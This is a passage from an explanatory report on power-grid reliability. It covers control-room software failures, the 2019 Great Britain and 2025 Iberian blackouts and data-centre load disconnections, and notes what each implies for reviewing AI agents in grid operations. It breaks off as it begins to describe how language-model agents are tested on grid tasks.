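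Engineers learn little about what to repair from a count of misoperations. NERC (2026) therefore planned a new annual report for protection engineers, due by the end of the year, that would examine events in depth instead of tracking a metric.

### The record of control-room software

AGC runs inside an energy management system (EMS), the software that operators use to monitor and control the grid. The EMS also handles alarms and runs a state estimator, which works out the most likely condition of the whole network from incomplete and slightly inconsistent measurements. Another program uses that estimate to test what would happen if a line or generator failed. An AI agent in a control room would probably rely on the same data and programs.

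NERC recorded 42 energy management system events in 2024 that were serious enough to categorise, up from 33 in 2023, although the five-year trend is downward. In 27 of them, a control room completely lost the ability to monitor or control its part of the grid. None of the 42 caused a loss of generation, transmission lines or customer load. A likely reason is that relays and governors do not depend on the control room.

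Software faults were the main cause over the five years, followed by communications and maintenance. In several of the 2024 failures, operators at one site were controlling an EMS at another and lost that control when the link between the sites failed. One link failed because a software licence had expired. In another case, staff replaced a broken satellite clock and configured the new time source incorrectly, and the company lost all monitoring and control. Ten events involved the state estimator or the program that tests for failures, mostly because of errors in the model of neighbouring networks. Companies had extended their models to cover more of the grid beyond their own borders, which also brought in more outside data that could be wrong.

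The average outage between 2020 and 2024 lasted 77 minutes, and NERC calculates that EMS software was available 99.992% of the time. That is equivalent to about 42 minutes of outage a year for each system. The calculation uses only categorised events, so it leaves out brief interruptions.

Availability also doesn't measure whether the software was right while it was running. In Texas, the state estimator reached a solution more than 99.98% of the time in 2025, but Texas RE puts the availability of the measurements most critical to the estimator at 92.4%. The estimator can fill many of these gaps because engineers designed it to work with missing data. An agent that read the raw measurements would need its own way of detecting which ones were missing or out of date.

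## The Great Britain blackout of 9 August 2019

Misoperations are counted separately for each piece of equipment, so the counts reveal little about how thousands of automatic devices behave when they all respond to the same disturbance, as happened in Great Britain on 9 August 2019. Lightning struck a transmission line north of London at 16:52, and 76 seconds later relays began cutting off 1.15 million customers.

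National Grid ESO, which ran the system at the time, stated in its *Publication of final technical report* that the system "operated as it should". That description and the opposite one, that protection failed, are both too loose to help a reviewer, because the automatic devices involved behaved in very different ways that evening.

### From the lightning strike to load shedding

Demand was about 29 GW that afternoon, and wind supplied over 30% of generation. National Grid ESO held enough automatic frequency response to cover a sudden loss of 1,000 MW, the largest single loss it had to plan for at the time.

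The lightning caused a short circuit between one of the line's conductors and a steel tower. Breakers at the two ends opened after 70 and 74 milliseconds, within the Grid Code's 80-millisecond limit, and automatic equipment returned the line to service 20 seconds later. These figures come from the line owner's account in National Grid ESO's *Appendices to the Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019). Less than two minutes earlier, lightning had tripped another 400-kilovolt line, in Northumberland, without any loss of generation.

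This time the grid began losing generation immediately. The table combines Ofgem's estimates with timings from National Grid ESO's *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019). The ranges reflect low and high estimates of the RoCoF trips.

| Time | Event | Power lost (MW) | Running total (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16:52:33.49 | Lightning causes a short circuit | – | 0 |
| 16:52:33.56 | Breakers clear the fault | – | 0 |
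| 16:52:33 | Vector shift relays trip small generators | About 150 | 150 |
| 16:52:33.73 to 33.84 | Hornsea 1 wind farm drops from 799 MW to 62 MW | 737 | 887 |
| 16:52:34 | Steam turbine trips at Little Barford, a gas-fired power station | 244 | 1,131 |
| 16:52:34 | RoCoF relays trip more small generators | 350–430 | 1,481–1,561 |
| 16:52:58 | Frequency stops falling at 49.1 Hz | – | 1,481–1,561 |
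| From 16:53:10 | Output falls or demand rises over 30 seconds, cause unknown | 100 | 1,581–1,661 |
| 16:53:31 | First gas turbine trips at Little Barford | 210 | 1,791–1,871 |
| About 16:53:40 | Small generators trip at 49 Hz | 200 net | 1,991–2,071 |
| 16:53:49 | Load shedding starts at 48.8 Hz, and more small generation disappears | About 550 | 2,541–2,621 |
| 16:53:58 | Staff shut down Little Barford's second gas turbine | 187 | 2,728–2,808 |

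National Grid ESO put the total loss of generation at only 1,878 MW because its cumulative table left out the losses of 100, 200 and 550 MW. Ofgem puts the loss of distributed generation at 1,300 to 1,500 MW. Hornsea and Little Barford together lost 1,378 MW, so the small generators may have accounted for more of the loss than the two large ones.

Frequency had recovered to 49.2 Hz when the first gas turbine tripped. By then National Grid ESO had used all its automatic response, so frequency fell again until load shedding stopped the fall. The control room then called on another 1,240 MW. Frequency was back at 50 Hz within five minutes of the strike, and network companies had reconnected everyone within 45 minutes.

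The Energy Emergencies Executive Committee's *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020), a joint review by government, regulator and industry, reports that an oil refinery's own safety system shut it down and that it took several weeks to resume full operation. Four hospitals switched to backup power. Load shedding had disconnected two of them, and their own safety systems had disconnected the other two.

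### How close the grid was to the RoCoF limit

National Grid ESO put the grid's inertia at 210 gigavolt-ampere-seconds, which is equivalent to 210 GW·s in the RoCoF formula. Before the RoCoF relays acted, the grid had lost 1.131 GW, so

RoCoF = 50 × 1.131 / (2 × 210) = 0.135 Hz per second

Many small generators still had relays set to trip at 0.125 Hz per second. At this level of inertia, a loss of 1,050 MW would reach that rate. The same formula shows how much each loss contributed:

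| Loss | Size (MW) | RoCoF (Hz per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Hornsea and vector shift trips | 887 | 0.106 |
| Hornsea and Little Barford's steam turbine | 981 | 0.117 |
| All three | 1,131 | 0.135 |
| All three, plus 350 MW of RoCoF trips | 1,481 | 0.176 |

If any one of the three initial losses had not happened, the calculated rate would have stayed below the limit. The 150 MW of vector shift trips, which National Grid ESO considered normal for a lightning strike, were therefore enough to set off the RoCoF relays once the two larger plants had failed. The calculated rates are averages for the whole grid, and local rates differ. National Grid ESO concluded only that some parts of the system may have exceeded the limit.

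The margin was small even for the loss that National Grid ESO had planned for. If 1,000 MW had been lost, frequency would have fallen by 0.119 Hz per second. With actual inertia of 200 GW·s instead of 210, the rate would have reached 0.125. Ofgem found that the estimate of how much inertia customers' equipment contributed was based on only eight events from 2016 and 2017, when demand and inertia were higher.

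National Grid ESO called the near-simultaneous loss of two large generators extremely rare, and its security standard did not require it to prepare for one. But Ofgem identified a single fault that could have had a similar result. Three generators near Saltend, in northern England, were exporting 969 MW through a pair of circuits on the same towers. A fault on both circuits would have disconnected the generators and set off vector shift relays elsewhere. Just 81 MW disconnected by those relays would have brought the loss to 1,050 MW, and Ofgem calculated that the total would have reached at least 1,600 MW once the RoCoF relays had acted.

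National Grid ESO's policy was to prepare for combined losses from generators and vector shift when the weather was bad or when it judged the cost worthwhile. Its weather service had moved East Anglia into the highest category of lightning risk at 16:44, eight minutes before the strike. But extra inertia was expensive. According to National Grid ESO, tolerating a loss 1 MW larger generally meant adding about 20 MW of conventional generation.

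### What worked and what did not

The main automatic actions that evening fall into four groups:

| Result | Automatic actions |
|---|---|
| Worked and helped the grid | Line protection, automatic reclosing, first stage of load shedding |
| Followed their settings but made the shortage worse | Vector shift and RoCoF relays |
| Malfunctioned | Hornsea's voltage control |
| Cause never fully established | Trip of Little Barford's steam turbine |

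The line protection worked as its owner intended. Load shedding also served its main purpose, but it reduced demand by much less than one would expect from the number of customers disconnected.

No local network had separated from the main grid, but the disturbance was large enough to trip the loss-of-mains relays. Each relay protected its own generator as designed, but together they disconnected about 500 to 580 MW of generation while the grid was short of power.

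The Hornsea 1 wind farm, 120 km off the Yorkshire coast, was still under construction. Onshore equipment regulates the voltage where the wind farm connects to the grid, and each turbine has its own controller. When the lightning strike lowered the grid's voltage, the onshore equipment correctly injected reactive power. The turbine controllers then reacted incorrectly, and the two levels of control began to counteract each other. Ørsted, the wind farm's operator, traced this to a poorly damped resonance, an electrical oscillation that does not die away quickly enough.

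The wind farm switched between injecting and absorbing reactive power, and the voltage on its internal cables fell from 34 kilovolts to about 20. A turbine needs about 1.7 times as much current to deliver the same power at 20 kilovolts as at 34, so overcurrent protection shut down the turbines in two of the farm's three sections in 107 milliseconds. The control system had malfunctioned, but the turbines' protection worked and may have saved their generators from permanent damage. One transformer and one offshore circuit were out of service, which weakened the internal network and contributed to the instability.

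At Little Barford, three sensors measured the speed of the steam turbine. Their readings differed by more than the allowed amount, so the control system shut the turbine down. RWE, the station's owner, could not establish why. Ofgem's preliminary view was that the lightning fault had disturbed the readings. If so, having three sensors did not help, because the same disturbance affected them all.

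The gas turbines could have kept running by sending their steam around the stopped turbine and into a condenser, but pressure rose in the bypass pipework. One gas turbine shut down automatically after about a minute, and staff stopped the other by hand about half a minute later out of concern for safety. Ofgem did not find a root cause for the pressure either. RWE has since adjusted the tolerances on the speed measurements, balanced the steam flows and used spare pressure capacity in the pipework.

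### Frequency response that fell short

National Grid ESO had arranged 1,022 MW of primary response, which is due within 10 seconds. Ofgem found that providers delivered 17% (about 174 MW) less than they should have. Secondary response, due within 30 seconds, fell short by 14%.

National Grid ESO gave a more favourable account, reporting that the providers whose performance it had checked delivered 89% of their primary response. Its results varied widely by service:

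| Type of primary response | Amount held (MW) | Share delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Large generators with a mandatory duty to respond | 284 | 103% |
| Commercial providers that adjust continuously | 259 | 74% |
| Enhanced frequency response, a faster commercial service | 227 | 94% |
| Interconnectors (cables to other countries' grids) | 200 | 100% |
| Commercial providers that switch at a set frequency | 21 | 0% |
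| Similar providers hired by auction | 31 | 71% |

The two accounts conflict most over the mandatory generators, which Ofgem says fell about 25% short. Part of the difference may come from timing, because National Grid ESO's figures are for delivery at 30 seconds, when a generator that missed the 10-second deadline could have caught up. The ESO's timeline shows at least 650 MW of response about 10 seconds after the fault and 900 MW after 30 seconds.

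Ofgem found that National Grid ESO could not demonstrate a robust process for checking whether individual providers delivered, so a provider could have performed poorly for some time before anyone noticed. Ofgem did not trace the shortfall to a technical fault at each provider. Load shedding caused another problem by disconnecting some local networks that contained generators National Grid ESO was paying for response or reserve.

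Ofgem did not believe that full delivery would have prevented the blackout. The plan covered a loss of 1,000 MW, but the grid lost nearly 1,500 MW in about the first second. The missing 174 MW was much smaller than that gap.

### Why 892 MW of load shedding gave 350 MW of relief

Ofgem reported that the first stage of LFDD disconnected 892 MW of demand at 48.8 Hz. National Grid ESO had earlier reported 931 MW. But demand on the transmission network fell by only about 350 MW, so about 550 MW of distributed generation must have been lost at about the same time.

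Some of the lost generation was probably on the circuits that the relays disconnected. This may not explain the whole gap, because Ofgem describes the 892 MW as net demand, which should already allow for generation on those circuits. Other generators may have tripped because of their own low-frequency settings. Ofgem said the reasons needed further study. The Energy Emergencies Executive Committee thought load shedding was the most likely cause, but warned that simplifications in National Grid ESO's model made the 550 MW figure uncertain.

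The stage also disconnected less demand than planned, cutting only about 4% of demand at the time instead of 5% of winter peak demand. Frequency was back above 48.8 Hz within 200 milliseconds, and some relays did not trip because their measurement error, though within the permitted range, made them trip only at a slightly lower frequency. In southern Scotland, where shedding should start at 48.5 Hz, relays with a wrong setting disconnected 22 MW that should have stayed connected.

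Each 100 MW of disconnected demand gave the grid about 39 MW of relief. At that ratio, the network companies would have needed to disconnect nearly 2,300 MW to get 892 MW of relief. The actual relief was enough on 9 August, but a larger shortage would have triggered the scheme's later stages.

A reviewer should therefore ask how an AI agent's developer measures the result of an action. An agent that counted only the demand that the breakers disconnected would have overestimated the relief to the grid by a factor of two and a half.

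### The trains that needed a technician

The worst disruption to the public came from trains whose power supply had not failed. The frequency on the overhead lines fell with the grid's, and 29 Govia Thameslink Railway trains shut down within 200 milliseconds of the frequency dropping below 49 Hz. The Office of Rail and Road's *Report following railway power disruption on 9th August 2019* (2020) explains why many of them could not restart.

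Siemens, the manufacturer, had programmed the trains to disconnect their drives below 49 Hz. At abnormal frequencies, a train's power converter can interfere with railway signals. This risk ends when the frequency recovers, and Siemens told the regulator that in the original design the converters restarted automatically above 49.5 Hz.

The trains had two versions of the control software. On those with the older version, a driver could clear the lockout by restarting the train's systems, and seven trains recovered this way. Siemens had removed that option from the newer version because a driver who did not know why a train had shut down might restore power to damaged equipment and cause a fire or an electric shock. The newer version required a technician to connect a laptop and find the cause before clearing certain lockouts. Siemens had included lockouts caused by low supply frequency, which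 it later accepted was a mistake.

Most other conditions that cause a permanent lockout arise inside a single train, but low frequency affects every train on the network at once. Twenty-two trains needed a technician, and the operator immediately sent 18 with laptops, but some trains were hard to reach. Staff evacuated 30 trains, including one that was stuck behind the others. Train companies cancelled 371 services and partly cancelled another 220.

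The software change was reasonable for a train with an electrical fault, but Siemens had not thought enough about what would happen if the same condition stopped a whole fleet. Developers of AI agents face a similar choice when deciding what an agent should do after it detects abnormal data. Requiring a specialist to restart the agent is cautious if only one stops, but if fifty stop together, the owner needs enough specialists or another safe way to run the equipment.

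### What the checks before the blackout missed

National Grid ESO and Ørsted held 14 meetings about Hornsea's compliance with the Grid Code between 2017 and 2019. Ørsted submitted simulations showing that the wind farm could stay connected through a fault, and National Grid ESO accepted them. Two sections had passed the tests needed to run at full output, and the third still had limited permission. But Ofgem found that National Grid ESO had relied heavily on Ørsted's own certification and had a limited understanding of how the onshore and offshore controls interacted.

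National Grid ESO also relied on the word of the owner, RWE, at Little Barford. ESO's records list tests of the voltage regulators and governors in 2012 and 2013, after RWE had refurbished the station. But for the requirement to stay connected through a network fault, ESO accepted RWE's confirmation that the work had changed nothing, and nobody tested this independently.

Ørsted and its turbine manufacturer already knew of a weakness in Hornsea's voltage control. Their modelling had predicted problems when the wind farm reached its full planned capacity of 1,200 MW, but they had not discussed this with National Grid ESO. The manufacturer had prepared a software update, which Ørsted planned to install on 13 August according to Ofgem, or 14 August according to the Energy Emergencies Executive Committee. They installed it on 10 August, the day after the blackout.

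The modelling had not predicted instability at 799 MW, or a shutdown even at full capacity, so it would be unfair to say that Ørsted knew the wind farm would fail. About ten minutes before the lightning strike, a 2% change in voltage set off similar oscillations, which died away, but Ørsted identified this warning only during its later investigation.

Communication was also poor during the event. Hornsea did not tell National Grid ESO directly that it had lost 737 MW, and it began restarting two sections without coordinating with the control room. National Grid ESO later let both Hornsea and Little Barford reconnect before anyone had established the root causes of their failures.

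The problem with the small generators was much older. After a similar loss of generation caused load shedding in May 2008, the industry changed its code so that generators above 5 MW would stay connected down to 47 Hz. Owners changed the settings on more than 4 GW of existing plant, and National Grid ESO told the inquiry that the remainder had seemed too small to justify the effort. On 9 August 2019, more than 200 MW of small generation tripped at 49 Hz. Some owners may never have changed their settings. Ofgem received information that manufacturers had built limits into some generators' power electronics that the owners and network companies did not know about.

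The industry had raised the RoCoF setting for generators above 5 MW in 2014. The Energy Emergencies Executive Committee says all relevant sites had complied by 2018, but Ofgem heard reports that some generators of this size still lost output during the event. Most smaller generators could legally keep the old setting.

The investigators could not settle these questions because most network companies recorded local generation only every half hour. A generator could trip and return between two readings without leaving a clear trace. National Grid ESO had to infer the first losses from changes in the power flowing through transformers. An AI agent in the control room would have lacked the same data, however well it reasoned.

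### Penalties and repairs

The owners of Hornsea and Little Barford each paid £4.5 million into Ofgem's redress fund. Two network companies in eastern and south-eastern England paid £1.5 million between them because their systems had reconnected customers before National Grid ESO gave permission. The payments were voluntary, and Ofgem made no formal legal finding against the companies. It also found no breach by National Grid ESO that had contributed to the blackout.

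Ofgem recommended nine actions, including reviews of the load-shedding scheme, compliance testing for complex generators, and the reserves held for simultaneous losses. It also wanted to examine how the system operator was governed. The operator became a separate organisation, NESO, in October 2024. Siemens committed to writing a software patch so that low frequency would no longer lock trains out permanently.

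The largest repair was to the loss-of-mains relays. The industry had started the Accelerated Loss of Mains Change Programme in 2019 to help owners of small generators replace or adjust them. According to Utility Week, the new RoCoF setting is 1 Hz per second, eight times the old threshold, with a delay of half a second. With the inertia of 9 August, the grid would have to lose 8,400 MW to reach that rate. The programme also aimed to replace vector shift protection, which the code had already banned for generators connected after 1 February 2018.

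These changes might well have prevented the blackout. Without any loss-of-mains trips, the grid would have lost 981 MW in the first second, just within the 1,000 MW that National Grid ESO had prepared for. Its simulations suggest that frequency would have stayed above 49.5 Hz after a 1,000 MW loss, even with the response that providers actually delivered. Little Barford's gas turbine might still have tripped a minute later, taking the loss to 1,191 MW, but frequency would have been much higher by then.

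National Grid ESO estimated in 2019 that about 2 GW of small generators had RoCoF relays with the sensitive setting and 8.5 GW had vector shift relays. The Accelerated Loss of Mains Change Programme's *Window One Report* records 1,933 approved applications in the first round, covering 4,352 MW, and about £6 million in payments to owners. The programme's *Window 3 Report* adds 943 applications and 1,457 MW from the third round.

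An owner could receive approval before finishing the work. Utility Week reported at one stage that 2,336 sites, totalling 4.9 GW, had made the changes. National Grid ESO's Graham Stein told the magazine that annual spending on the risk had already begun to fall from between £150 million and £200 million. However, the Accelerated Loss of Mains Change Programme's *Window 4 Report* describes a significant increase in costs over the summer because of grid conditions.

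The Accelerated Loss of Mains Change Programme's *Window 5 Report* describes good progress but also a significant number of sites where work remained. The programme's early reports therefore establish only that it removed part of the risk. A reviewer who wants to rely on small generators staying connected should ask NESO how much capacity still has the old settings.

The reviewer should also ask how anyone checked that equipment complied. According to National Grid's *Accelerated Loss of Mains Change Programme (ALoMCP)*, a page for owners of small generators, owners who think their equipment already complies can confirm it by filling in a form.

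## The Iberian blackout of 2025 and disconnecting data centres

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. The blackout affected more than 50 million people, and parts of Spain waited up to 16 hours for power to return. Generators in Spain had disconnected because voltage was too high, and each disconnection pushed it higher. In the British blackout of 2019, many small generators had disconnected because the grid's frequency was falling too fast.

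The European Network of Transmission System Operators for Electricity (ENTSO-E) set up a panel of 49 experts to find the technical causes of the blackout. Experts from Austria and Hungary, whose grids were unaffected, led the panel, which left liability to the national authorities. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes the event as the first blackout of its kind in Europe.

### How losing generators raised the voltage

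Losing a generator often lowers the voltage nearby, but in Spain it raised the voltage, for two reasons. Many generators had been absorbing reactive power, which holds voltage down, and they stopped when they tripped. The trips also left some transmission lines carrying less power, and lightly loaded lines add reactive power to the grid.

Most Spanish renewable plants could not correct this because they ran at a fixed power factor, which kept their reactive power proportional to their active power regardless of voltage. For example, a solar farm generating 100 MW might absorb 20 megavolt-amperes of reactive power (Mvar). If its output falls to 60 MW, it absorbs only 12 Mvar, even if voltage is already too high.

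The timings in the table come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing on the panel's findings. Other details come from *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the 472-page report in the trade magazine POWER.

| Time | Event | Generation lost (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce output as voltage rises | About 500 |
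| From 12:32:00 | Smaller wind and solar units reduce output or disconnect | 208 |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips on high voltage | 355 |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect | 727 |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants disconnect in five provinces | 928 |
| 12:33:19 | Generators in Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | – |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip | – |
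| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France, the last connection, disconnects | – |

The three main trips removed 2,010 MW. The second came 19 seconds after the first, and the third about a second later. Demand on the local networks also appeared to rise by about 317 MW, partly because rooftop solar panels tripped and the homes beneath them began drawing from the grid.

Voltage stayed more than 10% above normal for only 16 seconds, according to an extract from the panel's report in *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026). The European rules for classifying incidents count high voltage as a violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds, so the high voltage that blacked out two countries did not count as one in Spain.

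### Why load shedding could not stop the collapse

Under-frequency load shedding (UFLS) activated in both countries, and the panel confirmed that it worked as the rules required. But ENTSO-E concludes that it could not stop the blackout "due to its overvoltage nature".

Frequency on the peninsula began to fall only at about 12:33:19, after the three main trips. Two seconds later, the lines to France had disconnected. Load shedding corrects a shortage of active power, but this cascade came from a surplus of reactive power, which disconnecting customers tends to increase. The panel suggested blocking trips on feeders that are exporting power, as Britain's relay specification already allows.

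More inertia would not have solved the problem either, because Spain and Portugal still lost synchronism with the rest of Europe when the panel simulated it. The panel wants operators to update their emergency plans so that automatic defences can also detect fast changes in voltage. Until then, a load-shedding relay that passes every test can still be unsuitable for this kind of emergency.

### Protection settings that were wrong or unsuitable

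The panel found that many protection settings "diverged from applicable requirements or were not aligned with system needs". If a relay disconnects a plant at a voltage where the rules require it to stay connected, the plant's owner has made a mistake or broken a rule. If a relay follows the rules but still disconnects a plant the grid needs, the rules need changing.

Spain had both problems. POWER reports that some generators were set to trip below the required voltage, and that others tripped without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Even correct settings left little margin, because Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt network to reach 435 kilovolts for short periods, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. Portugal's upper operating limit was 420 kilovolts.

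In a cascade like this, one bad setting can also trip plants whose settings are correct. Suppose three plants trip at 435, 438 and 441 kilovolts, and losing any of them raises the voltage by 3 kilovolts. If the voltage reaches 436, the first plant trips and the voltage rises to 439. The second plant then trips, which raises the voltage to 442, and the third trips. If an engineer had set the first plant to trip at 441, all three would have stayed connected. Each owner could test its own relay without finding the problem, because the outcome depends on the other plants' thresholds.

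The panel could not explain every trip. According to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*, some plant owners in Spain said they had no fault records to provide. The panel recommends that network companies check protection settings and investigate unexpected trips on ordinary days, before the same faults can contribute to a blackout.

### Equipment that waited for a person

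The way Spain's grid controlled voltage suggests that it had too little automation, although the uncoordinated trips could suggest that it had too much. Operators switched the grid's shunt reactors, which lower voltage, by hand. At 12:32, about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected. Operators could not connect the rest in time because they had to decide which reactors to use and then switch them, and the first large trip came 57 seconds after voltage began its final rise.

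According to pv magazine, operators also could not see, in real time, the considerable gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying. Conventional power stations were supposed to meet their reactive power targets at least 75% of the time, and several large ones did not. Spanish rules set no standard for how the stations should respond to fast changes and no financial penalty for missing the target.

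Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, argued that reactors could not make up for generators that failed to control voltage dynamically, because reactors can only be switched on or off while generators can adjust continuously. This is a fair point about fine control, but the panel's simulations suggest that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. The panel recommended that generators respond to voltage and that operators automate the reactors.

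Operators had disconnected some of the reactors earlier because voltage dipped when power on the European grid swung back and forth. These oscillations occurred in two episodes in the half hour before the blackout, one at 0.63 Hz and the other at 0.2 Hz. Operators also followed a procedure agreed between the Spanish and French operators, which included reducing exports and reconnecting lines within Spain. The procedure damped the oscillations but raised the voltage, which stayed within limits at that stage.

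The side effect occurs because the reactive power a line consumes depends on the square of its current. For example, a line might produce 80 Mvar and, at its present load, consume 80. Reconnecting an identical line beside it splits the current equally between them, so each line consumes only 20 Mvar while still producing 80. The pair then has a surplus of 120 Mvar. Operators who watched only the oscillations would have missed this surplus and judged the procedure a success.

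Automatically switched reactors would need careful design too. A swing at 0.2 Hz takes five seconds, so a controller that reacted instantly might have switched reactors in and out with each swing. With a suitable delay, it could have reconnected them once the oscillations ended. An AI agent might also have recommended reconnecting them, but a controller that compares voltage with a threshold would be faster and much easier to test. An agent would have had more time to help earlier in the day, for example by warning that reactors were still disconnected after the oscillations.

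### No single cause

The panel attributed the blackout to many interacting factors and concluded that none of them would have caused it alone. The companies involved have emphasised different factors. Red Eléctrica (2026) said the panel's report showed it had not failed, and stressed the oscillations, the improper disconnections and the generators' poor voltage control. The association of Spain's large utilities blamed Red Eléctrica. The association's president, Marina Serrano, said the operator had scheduled the year's lowest level of conventional generation that day and ignored earlier voltage warnings, according to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026).

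Each side's account omits what the other side could have fixed. Better settings would have kept more plants connected, and those settings would have mattered less if more reactors had been in service. The evidence also doesn't support blaming renewable energy in general. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, says that neither too much renewable energy nor too little inertia caused the collapse. Wind and solar plants made it worse largely because Spanish rules had them hold a fixed power factor, even though many could have helped to control voltage.

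Spain has started to change this. By late October 2026, Red Eléctrica had enabled 15 GW of renewable capacity to control voltage, including 5 GW in the previous three months (Acosta, 2026, *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón*). That was about 46% of the 32.5 GW that could do so.

### Data centres that disconnect themselves

Customers' equipment can cause a similar problem when it disconnects. On 10 July 2024 about 1,500 MW of data-centre demand left the eastern North American grid within 82 seconds. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025) traces this to a failed lightning arrester, which caused a permanent short circuit on a 230-kilovolt line. Automatic equipment kept trying to return the line to service, and every attempt caused another short circuit and another dip in voltage:

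| Seconds after the first fault | What happened | Length of dip (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lightning arrester fails | 42 |
| 0.5 | Both ends of the line reclose | 66 |
| 15.9 | One end recloses | 58 |
| 21.3 | The other end recloses | 50 |
| 76.2 | The first end recloses again | 66 |
| 81.7 | The other end recloses again | 59 |

The line's protection cleared all six faults correctly, and the data centres were disconnected by their own equipment, not the utility's. A data centre has an uninterruptible power supply, usually with batteries, that takes over when voltage dips. Most such systems return to the grid soon after voltage recovers, but the systems at some of these data centres also counted the dips. A typical scheme switches to backup power after three dips in a minute and stays there until someone reconnects it by hand. About 1,260 MW of load disconnected at the third dip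 and did not return for hours.

A counting rule that required four dips in a minute would have delayed the transfer by only about five seconds. A rule that required three dips in ten seconds would never have triggered the transfer, because the dips came in pairs. Nobody had compared the data centres' rule with the timing of the line's reclosing equipment, although both were fixed and an engineer could have checked them on paper.

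The grid coped, with frequency rising to only 60.047 Hz and operators disconnecting capacitors to bring down the voltage, which had reached 7% above normal. A larger event followed in northern Virginia on 22 July 2026, according to PJM, the region's grid operator. A line failed, its protection worked, and 2,970 MW of data centres switched to backup power. Voltage rose because the lines were suddenly carrying less power, and the high voltage caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. Total demand in PJM's area fell by 3,779 MW (3.8%), from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW. The two waves add up to more than this, possibly because other demand changed at the same time.

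In the second wave, as in the Spanish cascade, equipment disconnected, voltage rose, and the higher voltage caused more equipment to disconnect. Virginia lost demand rather than generation, so its frequency rose. Unlike in Spain, the process stopped. PJM brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes and saw no significant harm to reliability.

Inside a data centre, the same event looks like a success. Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, points out in POWER's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026) that the computers kept running and the backup equipment did what its owners had set it to do. Cautious settings make sense for each owner, because switching to batteries costs almost nothing and a power failure can be very expensive. Savalia blames the combined result on companies copying the same designs from one campus to the next. PJM's Emanuel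 Bernabeu said more bluntly that the data centres were "disconnecting too early".

### NERC's alert and the missing settings

Planning studies had not predicted these losses, as NERC (2026) acknowledged in April. On 4 May it issued a Level 3 alert, the highest of its three levels. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) lists seven "Essential Actions" for grid companies. Several of them concern information that grid companies often lack:

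- the voltage and frequency at which each site's protection disconnects it, and the settings of its backup power supplies
- the voltage and delay at which the site will reconnect
- later changes to its equipment or settings, which should prompt a new study
- recordings of how the site behaves during real disturbances

NERC also wants grid companies to test new sites with the computers running, if possible by raising and lowering the voltage by 10%. It asks operators to set up direct communication with data centres, but that would help little during a disturbance. According to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026), load drops and oscillations of this kind happen within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond.

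Despite their name, the Essential Actions are voluntary. Grid companies had to acknowledge the alert and report on their progress by 3 August, but NERC cannot penalise them for failing to act. The alert did not cover data centres, so a grid company could ask for their settings but could not demand them.

FERC ordered NERC to submit a first set of binding standards by the end of 2026, though PJM doesn't expect minimum requirements for staying connected through voltage dips until 2027. The first standards passed their final industry ballot in October. Walton (2026) reported in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that they would apply to sites of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kilovolts or above. A hundred 40 MW sites with the same settings could still disconnect together, removing 4,000 MW of demand, much as Britain's many small generators disconnected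 together under rules that covered only larger ones. NERC and PJM filed separate proposals with FERC in November, according to Patel (2026) in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*. PJM's proposal aims to keep data centres connected during routine disturbances (PJM, 2026).

### One disturbance, many owners

Similar settings can turn a small risk at each site into a large one for the grid. Suppose 100 data centres use 30 MW each, and each has a 2% chance of disconnecting during a voltage dip. If their responses are independent, a dip disconnects two sites on average, or 60 MW, and fewer than one dip in 10,000 disconnects ten or more. If all 100 have identical settings and are exposed to the same voltage, they either all stay connected or all disconnect. The average loss is still 60 MW, but one dip in fifty disconnects all 3,000 MW at once. An owner who looks only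 at its own site would find the same 2% risk in both cases.

Different owners can end up with similar settings without coordinating, because they follow the same regulation, buy from the same manufacturer or leave the factory defaults unchanged. In Spain, the panel found several conventional generators whose voltage-control settings seemed to be manufacturers' defaults. The grid operator may not learn how similar the sites are until they respond at the same time.

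AI agents could create the same problem if many companies used agents built on the same language model. Each company might test its agent alone and reasonably allow it to switch to backup power when the grid looks unstable. NERC's remedy for data centres is to collect their settings and add them to a model of the grid. This would work poorly for AI agents because they may have no fixed threshold to report. Grid planners would have to estimate the agents' response by testing them on many disturbances, then repeat the tests whenever a supplier updated the language model.

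## How language-model agents perform on grid tasks

AI agents that act on models of the grid were still mostly academic prototypes in mid-2026, as Trashchenkov noted in *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026). Their developers test them in simulation, mostly on networks far smaller than a real grid. The tests show what an agent can do with a well-defined problem, and the results depend heavily on the agent's language model and on what counts as success.

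### The model plans and a solver calculates

Most developers don't let the language model do the electrical calculations. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) turn this practice into a rule in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, where they say an agent should report a number only if a trusted tool calculated it and the result passed an explicit check.

The language model interprets the request, plans the steps, chooses the tools and explains the results. A conventional program, called a solver, does the mathematics. A separate program then checks the solver's result against physical and operating limits, such as the permitted voltage range. If the result fails, the software either lets the model retry a limited number of times or reports that it has no valid answer.

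The most common tool is a power-flow solver. It calculates the voltage at each bus and the power on each line from what every generator produces and every customer uses. A bus is a point where lines, generators or customers connect, and researchers measure a test network's size by its number of buses.

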